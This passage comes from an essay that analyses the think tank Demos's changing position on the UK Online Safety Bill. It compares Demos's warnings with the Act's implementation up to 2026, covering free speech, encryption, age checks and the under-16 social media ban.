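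Some critics went further and misdescribed the Bill. The Free Speech Union said that companies would have to remove lawful content that was psychologically harmful. Carnegie UK later called the belief that platforms would have to take down legal content "completely unfounded", and the text of the Bill supports this. The argument about fines still holds, because a company that fears being fined may remove posts that the law allows it to keep.

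Demos accepted that the Bill encouraged over-removal, and offered audits and appeals as the remedy. These would help, but most users whose posts are removed will never appeal. Demos's preference for changing platform design is a better answer, because it gives companies ways to reduce harm without deleting posts.

Index on Censorship's *The Way Forward* (2022) also quotes an August 2022 article by Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge. He asked how the law could rationally stop him from receiving information through the internet that it lets him receive in writing or by word of mouth. He thought the Bill infantilised adults by applying tests meant for the most sensitive minorities. Demos had argued in 2021 that online speech travels at unprecedented speed and scale, and that platforms decide how far it goes. That argument justifies limits on what a platform promotes to people who never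 asked for it, but it is a much weaker reason to keep a lawful post from an adult who looks for it.

Demos and Index mostly agreed about ministerial power. Index objected that a minister could designate content as harmful to adults for up to 28 days without Parliament's approval, and imagined a homophobic minister using this power against LGBTQ+ content. Demos had already called ministers' powers excessive, including the power to specify priority harms.

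The Free Speech Union, one of the critics, proposed an alternative called "warnings and consent", under which companies would tell adults what harmful content they were likely to see and let them choose whether to see it. Demos wanted users to have more control, but warned the joint committee against making them responsible for their own protection. It said a platform where harassment campaigns kept happening should not count as compliant just because it had an excellent system for reporting them.

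Harbinja argued that harmful speech should be either made illegal or left alone. Demos and its partners replied in *Free Speech for All* that prosecuting people for what they say threatens free expression more than removing their posts does. That is hard to dispute in any single case, though a platform, unlike a prosecutor, does not have to prove an offence in court.

### Did Demos change its mind?

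By June 2022 Demos sounded much closer to these critics. In written evidence to MPs that month, it gave two readings of the duties on legal but harmful content. If companies could set any terms they wished, harm from lawful posts might go "completely unaddressed". If the duties meant that companies should take down or demote certain kinds of lawful post, the government would in effect be deciding which legal speech to keep off the internet, which Demos called "a clear threat to freedom of expression".

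Ministers had already said that companies could choose their own terms, and Judson read the Bill the same way. She told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the duty was essentially to "enforce your terms and conditions, whatever they may be", and that even this would be a step forward. So the written evidence probably overstated the problem. Many platforms already had rules against abuse, and enforcing them would have addressed some of the harm.

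When Julian Knight asked Judson on 7 June whether the Bill damaged free speech, she replied, "Definitely. As it is currently written, it could be." Nine months earlier, Demos had rejected the charge that the draft Bill was "effectively censorship of legal speech". Its view had begun to change by the spring, when its position paper on the new Bill, *The Online Safety Bill*, supported the ambition to regulate but described the outlook as "not good".

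Between 2021 and 2022, Demos's opinion of the Bill changed more than its principles did. In both years it wanted the law to reduce harm from lawful speech, preferred to do this through platform design, and thought the protections for free expression were vague. In 2021 it accepted that regulation would lead to some extra removal of content, and hoped Parliament would add safeguards. The 2022 Bill lacked several of the safeguards Demos had asked for. Ministers had also not published a list of the legal content they meant to designate, as Perrin complained at the same hearing, so nobody could tell how much speech the duties would affect.

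### The content exemptions

Demos also disliked the Bill's special protections for speech. The Bill exempted recognised news publishers. It also required companies to offer a dedicated complaints procedure for journalistic content and to consider free expression when moderating content of democratic importance, meaning content that seems intended to contribute to political debate in the UK. The UK government's *Fact sheet on enhanced protections for journalism within the Online Safety Bill* calls a free press one of the pillars of a democratic society and presents the protections as a way to safeguard access to journalism. The government's concern was reasonable, since software that looks for terrorist propaganda can also catch a news report about it.

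Demos thought the protection for democratic content would do either too little or too much. If a company only had to consider the importance of political speech, it could treat this as a formality, or favour politicians over members of the public. If it had to leave such speech alone, people could pass off racist remarks about immigrants as political debate. *The Online Safety Bill: will it protect women online?*, a commentary on the draft, gave the example of women politicians, whose harassers often present abuse as political criticism.

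Judson told MPs that almost anyone could set up a website to meet the definition of a news publisher. John Nicolson, an MP on the committee, asked about Tommy Robinson, the far-right activist who calls himself a journalist, and she agreed that the protection for journalism might help such people. She wanted to remove the exemptions and strengthen everyone's rights instead. Perrin was less worried, because the department had told him that platforms' own terms would still apply to journalists. Harbinja wanted to merge the protections for journalism and democratic content, since courts define political speech broadly and could not draw a clear line between the two.

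Demos also argued that if a company has found a proportionate measure that reduces harm while protecting rights, exempting some content from that measure makes the service less safe. This argument is persuasive for a limit on mass tagging, which does not stop a newspaper from publishing, but less so for removal, because a news story may be worthless by the time an ordinary appeal succeeds.

In *Free Speech for All*, Lexie Kirkconnell-Kawana of the press regulator Impress warned that if Parliament dropped the duties on lawful content but kept the protection for democratic content, platforms would have a legal reason not to act against abuse of politicians.

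### Why ministers dropped the adult duties

Ministers chose this combination in November 2022. They announced the change in a UK government press release, *New protections for children and free speech added to internet laws*, and said the duties might lead companies to remove too many lawful posts. They also cited complaints that the Bill created "a quasi-legal category of speech", and said that future governments would now have no influence over how companies treated legal speech. They kept the duties to protect children.

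In *2022 Statement on the Online Safety Bill*, Donelan (2022), the Digital Secretary, also objected on moral grounds to censoring online what people could lawfully say in person. She replaced the duties with a "triple shield" that would require companies to remove illegal content, enforce their own terms of service and give adults user empowerment tools. The largest platforms could remove lawful content only if their terms allowed it, and would have to offer an appeal.

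Donelan's moral argument does not fit her own scheme very well, because the triple shield requires platforms to remove lawful insults that their terms ban, even though people may say the same things in the street. Her argument about government power was stronger, since ministers would no longer choose which lawful speech companies had to address in their terms. Harbinja had argued for dropping the duties, but she told UK Parliament afterwards that she did not think the change shifted the balance significantly in favour of free speech.

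Donelan also dropped a proposed offence of sending harmful communications. In June, Harbinja had cited that offence when she asked what harmful speech the adult duties would still cover. Without it, more harmful speech would remain legal, just as the duties to address such speech disappeared. The government partly filled the gap by keeping older offences covering abusive messages and promising a new one on encouraging self-harm. For other legal speech, the press release said platforms would "remain free to set any terms of service they wish". Demos had warned in June that this arrangement could leave harm unaddressed.

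## Why did Demos withdraw its support, and how do its warnings compare with the Act in force?

Demos withdrew its support for the Bill some time between April 2022, when it still thought Parliament could fix the text, and the start of February 2023. It did so partly because the adult duties were removed in November 2022, but it also objected to the tools that replaced them and to the Bill's plans for children, which ministers had kept.

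### From position paper to withdrawal

In its April 2022 position paper, *The Online Safety Bill*, Demos expressed "strong concerns" about the bill's drafting and likely results, but called them "not irremediable". It approved of holding platforms responsible for their systems rather than for each post that broke the rules. It also advised the government to learn from the EU's Digital Services Act, whose drafters had already dealt with many of the same problems.

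Judson and Kyle Taylor, the founder of the campaign group Fair Vote UK, announced that they were withdrawing support in PoliticsHome's *We can no longer support the Online Safety Bill*. They said their organisations had been a "critical friend" of the Bill, but that ministers had missed too many chances to correct it and had made unworkable additions.

The article is undated, but Judson and Taylor probably published it in late January or on about 1 February 2023. They attacked a government plan to ban content showing Channel crossings in "a positive light", which the Center for Data Innovation also attacked that January in *UK's Online Safety Bill Is Now Worse* (2023). Judson and Taylor also addressed peers who were about to review the Bill. The Bill finished its Commons stages on 17 January, according to the MP Alberto Costa, and on 1 February the family advice organisation Parent Zone described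 the Lords debate as still to come (*Online Safety Bill faces second reading in the House of Lords*, 2023).

### What Judson and Taylor objected to

Demos thought the Bill sorted harm into three crude categories: illegal content, content unsuitable for children, and unpleasant content that adults would rather not see. These left out dangerous health misinformation, political disinformation and the reach of misogynistic influencers. Demos also feared that if platforms had to act only on illegal speech, governments would keep making more speech illegal. Its example was the Channel crossings plan, which campaigners expected to restrict legitimate posts about refugees, with software making most of the decisions.

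Donelan had dropped the adult duties in order to protect lawful speech, but Judson and Taylor replied that the change might leave people with less of it. Their prediction depends on how politicians behave, though, and ministers would have found it easier to designate lawful content as harmful than to create a new criminal offence, which usually needs an Act of Parliament.

They also criticised the user empowerment tools. A politician can use a filter to avoid seeing a false rumour about herself, but her voters still see it, and the platform can still promote it and earn money from it. "Harm doesn't stop just because some people choose not to look at it," they wrote. The tools help where seeing the material is itself the harm, as it may be for someone recovering from an eating disorder, but they do very little about a campaign meant to influence other people.

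Judson and Taylor also said the Bill would put barriers between children and harmful content instead of making services safer overall. They feared that this would limit children's access to information and make platforms collect more data from everyone to check ages, and that it might undermine private messaging.

### Privacy, encryption and anonymity

Demos had made most of the privacy argument in its September 2021 evidence. As with free expression, the draft Bill required companies only to "have regard to" protecting users' privacy from unwarranted infringements. Demos pointed out that this duty applied only to safety policies and left "unwarranted" undefined.

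Demos's main concern was end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. If a regulator orders a company to look for illegal images in private chats, the company has to weaken the encryption or check messages on the user's device before they are sent. Demos opposed any requirement incompatible with end-to-end encryption. It thought that such a requirement would put all users at greater risk, including the children it was meant to protect, and that authoritarian governments would demand the same access. Demos was also alarmed by official guidance suggesting that companies could turn off encryption for children's accounts.

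Demos still wanted platforms to have a duty of care in private channels. It accepted that the law could require them to:

- let users block and report one another
- let users forward messages to moderators
- show users when someone has forwarded a message
- analyse metadata, such as records of who contacts whom and when, to find high-risk users.

Metadata could show that an adult is messaging dozens of children he doesn't know, without anyone reading the messages. It could also show that a civil servant has been in touch with a journalist, so this measure would need its own privacy limits.

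Demos thought people should be able to hide their identity from the platform as well as from other users. Journalists, whistleblowers, sex workers, LGBT+ people and undocumented migrants may be in danger if a company holds their details. Demos also expected Facebook and Google to capture the market for identity checks, which would give them even more personal data. It accepted that companies should answer legitimate police requests under judicial oversight.

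### The case for age checks and scanning

Demos's measures for private channels depend heavily on somebody complaining. A child who receives threatening messages may complain, but two adults exchanging abuse images have no reason to report each other. Scanning for known images can detect such exchanges, which metadata often doesn't reveal. This is the best argument for scanning, and it applies equally to encrypted services.

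The drawback is that scanning covers everyone's messages. Index on Censorship's *New legal opinion on the Online Safety Bill* warned that the Bill's notices, which would let Ofcom impose scanning technology on messaging apps, amounted to a "de facto ban" on end-to-end encryption. Parliament kept a version of the power, although ministers said in September 2023 that Ofcom could use it only where scanning was technically feasible. Ofcom has since tightened its general rules on abuse material in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026).

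Clean Up The Internet, a non-profit group, disagrees with Demos about anonymity. It links fake and anonymous accounts to bullying, fraud and misinformation, and helped get user identity verification into the Act. The largest platforms must offer adults a way to verify their identity, but adults may decline. This avoids the compulsory verification Demos feared, though an unverified whistleblower loses part of her audience if other users filter out unverified accounts.

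Some services cannot be redesigned for children because they offer only adult material. On a pornography site, an age check is the obvious safety measure. Ofcom reported in *UK children protected from more high-risk sites* (2026) that several sites dedicated to harmful content had blocked the UK or introduced age checks after its staff contacted them. Demos's objection to age checks is much more persuasive for general social media, where children and adults share the same feeds.

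### What the Act leaves out

The Act's duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and its main duties to protect children that July. In *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for MPs, Woodhouse (2026) expects full implementation by mid-2027. The extra duties on the largest services, including user empowerment tools for adults, come last in Ofcom's programme, so it is too early to judge how well those tools work.

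The evidence is better on the threats that Judson and Taylor said the Bill would miss. In summer 2024, false claims about the killer of three girls in Southport helped to set off riots in several English towns. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee investigated, and its chair, Chi Onwurah, told MPs that it had found little evidence that the Act would have made a difference had it been fully in force (Parallel Parliament's *Social Media*). The fact-checkers at Full Fact also consider the Act unfit to deal with harmful misinformation, and blame the removal of the adult duties and the focus on harm to individuals (*Our policy calls*). Slow implementation can't explain this gap, because the adult duties are not in the Act.

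The prediction that the list of illegal speech would keep growing has held up less clearly. The priority offences, which platforms must act against proactively, now include immigration offences, and Full Fact wants the government to add electoral offences such as making false statements. But these are already crimes, so adding them to the list gives platforms more to police without making any new speech illegal. The risk is that platforms will remove lawful posts that resemble the offence, as campaigners feared would happen under the Channel crossings plan.

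### Age checks and lawful posts

People completed more than 69 million age checks across 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin in *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026). Among children asked to prove their age, the share who met a "highly effective" check rose from 25 per cent in July 2025 to 43 per cent in January 2026. Ofcom uses that term for methods such as estimating age from a face, but not for asking for a date of birth.

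Some lawful material soon ended up behind these checks. Irandoost and Parry, in *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation*, told the Lords about cases that BBC Verify had found within days of the July 2025 start. X restricted a video of a man searching rubble in Gaza for his family, although the video showed no bodies. X also restricted footage of a drone exploding over Ukraine and a speech about grooming gangs that anyone could watch on Parliament's website. It lifted the warning on the Gaza video after the BBC contacted the company.

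These cases confirm Demos's 2021 warning that filters meant for children would catch the wrong things, but they do not show how often this happens. Irandoost and Parry note that EU law makes platforms report the outcomes of complaints, and that platforms there reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed over two years. People appeal when they think they have a good case, so the error rate across all decisions is probably lower. The UK Act does not expressly list complaint outcomes among the information Ofcom can make platforms publish.

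The privacy warning has some support too. More than 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal the Act, and Internet Society's *Briefing Online Safety Act* (2025) describes alarm about how outside companies running age checks store and share personal data. This is evidence of distrust more than of actual misuse. Better technology could reduce the problem. The Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge suggested that a mobile network that already knows a customer's age could send a website a cryptographic token confirming only that the customer is an adult.

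Children can get around the age checks, but apparently few do. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms* reports Ofcom's findings that 5 per cent of children said they had bypassed an age check, and that a quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a virtual private network (VPN), which can hide the country they are in, in the previous six months. The true rate of evasion could lie anywhere between the two figures, because children may not admit to bypassing checks and people also use VPNs for other reasons.

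### Are children seeing less harmful content?

Before the children's duties began, 70 per cent of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had come across harmful content, according to MLex's *Large share of UK teens saw harmful content online* (2025). In May 2026 the charity CARE put the figure at 73 per cent over a four-week period, which Ofcom described as little change (*Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety*, 2026). Ofcom published its first statutory *Report on content harmful to children* (2026) that October. William (2026) reported Ofcom's view that the new measures had not "significantly" changed the amount of harm (*Online safety laws has so far not helped protect children in UK*).

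This is bad news for the Act, but the measure is crude. A child who sees one harmful video in four weeks counts the same as a child who sees fifty, so a large fall in repeated exposure could leave the figure unchanged. Age checks were also far from universal in January 2026, so the figure can't show that they fail when platforms use them properly.

Ofcom's own account of the cause is closer to Demos's. Ofcom called content feeds children's "primary pathway to harm", and Demos had told MPs and peers in 2021 that the algorithms choosing what people see deserved at least as much attention as those removing posts. CARE reported that neither TikTok nor YouTube had committed to significant changes to their feeds. Both companies said their feeds were already safe.

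Elsewhere, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, credited the regulator's pressure with "significant safety improvements – particularly against grooming" (STV News' *Some big tech 'still failing to take action on children's safety'*). Meta, for instance, agreed to hide teenagers' lists of connections by default, which makes it harder for a stranger to look through a child's friends. Demos wanted this kind of design change, and Ofcom obtained it under an Act that Demos had thought too focused on content.

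### A weak law or a cautious regulator?

On 3 November 2026, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked four people who had helped to shape the law whether it needed fundamental reform, as part of its inquiry *The Online Safety Act* (2026). Jeremy Wright, the minister responsible for the 2019 White Paper, thought the law's structure would last and said it "allows for more action than the regulator is prepared to take". He added that a lack of improvement might mean the law was keeping pace with multiplying harms. That is possible, but the exposure figures alone can't confirm it.

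Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped to develop the duty of care, gave the evidence that best fits Demos's 2021 warning that moderation might crowd out design. She said Ofcom's codes concentrated on takedown systems and age verification, the two things the Act had specifically required. But she wanted to keep the present approach, because a new law would give companies a reason to stop complying with the Act, and enforcement had barely begun.

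Damian Collins, who had chaired the joint committee on the draft Bill, blamed Ofcom's reading of the law. Ofcom had told the Lords that platforms had no general obligation to scan for illegal content, but Collins pointed to their duty to prevent access to it. His complaint is almost the reverse of Demos's, because he wanted platforms to do more to find and remove content.

Graham Smith doubts that either more enforcement or a few amendments would be enough. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (2026) he argues that the Act has "defectively designed foundations", and expects Parliament to swing repeatedly between giving Ofcom discretion and writing detailed rules. He says platforms and users need to be able to predict what the law requires, so a regulator with broad powers must consult, gather evidence and hear objections, which makes it slow. He also points out that the government expected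 about 80 per cent of the UK services covered to have fewer than ten staff, so rules written with TikTok in mind fit most of them badly.

Smith's criticism also applies partly to Demos, because the broader duty Demos wanted would give Ofcom even more discretion. But Demos had also asked Parliament to sort services by risk, which would have spared many of the small forums Smith worries about.

Enforcement against a feed would help settle this disagreement. Ofcom has said it may fine Meta, TikTok or YouTube if their systems for preventing children's exposure to harmful content fall short. If Ofcom can make one of them redesign its recommendations under the present Act, Wright was correct about the Act's powers. If a court decides that the Act covers harmful items in a feed but not how the feed works, Demos read the text correctly.

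### The ban for under-16s

From 26 May 2027, services covered by new regulations must use highly effective age checks to keep under-16s off their platforms, according to the culture department's press release *Childhood first* (2026). The department expects the regulations to cover YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat, X and Discord. Children will still be able to use messaging apps. The government justifies the ban partly by public demand, as nine in ten parents supported a ban in its consultation (DCMS's *New rules to protect children online*, 2026).

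The ban is a very large version of the barrier that Judson and Taylor criticised, but its scope depends on how services are designed. It covers services that let users see one another's content and that either have an infinite feed or combine persuasive features, such as visible likes or recommendation algorithms, with prominent ways to interact. According to The European's *UK's under-16s social media ban risks giving parents false comfort, experts warn*, some experts fear that companies will have less incentive to redesign platforms once children have gone. However, a company could keep its younger users by removing the features that bring it under the ban. Few of the largest are likely to do so, since those features are central to their business.

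The Molly Rose Foundation, in *Social media bans are the wrong approach for children* (2026), opposes a ban and wants the government to fix the Act and build wellbeing into design. Ofcom has acknowledged that children may move to unregulated platforms, and plans to study this in the ban's first year (Slaughter and May's *UK to ban social media for under 16s*). Not all adults will have to show identity documents. DCMS says an account more than 16 years old or a linked credit card may be enough. This limits new data collection but does little for someone who wants to open an anonymous account.

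### What Demos has said since 2023

Demos has mostly moved on from online safety to what it calls epistemic security. The Demos report *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) defines this as a society's ability to produce and use reliable information. In *Epistemic security 2029* (2025), Demos lists "regulatory shortcomings" among the UK's weaknesses, along with struggling news organisations and foreign influence, and asks for new and renewed regulation. Demos also launched an Epistemic Security Network in 2025 for joint work on the subject. When an MP asked about the research that June, the minister Dan Jarvis replied that officials had contacted Demos, and named the Act as one of the government's "key levers" (Parallel Parliament's *Defending Democracy Taskforce*, 2025).

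Hannah Perry, interim director of Demos Digital, the think tank's digital policy unit, made the clearest statement about the Act in *New UK Prime Minister Should Elevate Defending Democracy Taskforce to Tackle Bots* (Perry, 2026). She described how footage of a tragedy spreads without context, algorithms built to hold attention carry the anger to millions, and political actors and bots then exploit it. She wanted Parliament to amend the Act so that Ofcom enforces the currently voluntary crisis protocols on platforms, and to add an "Elections Code" to curb online threats against candidates.

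Perry's proposals suggest that Demos now treats the Act as something to build on, even though it withdrew support from the Bill. She also returned to the subject of harmful disinformation, which Demos had asked the joint committee in 2021 to include in the Bill's scope. She cited the popularity of the under-16 ban as a sign that people want the government to confront the platforms, but did not say whether she supported the ban. She asked for a long-term plan for "public digital infrastructure", so that people would have other places to talk online.
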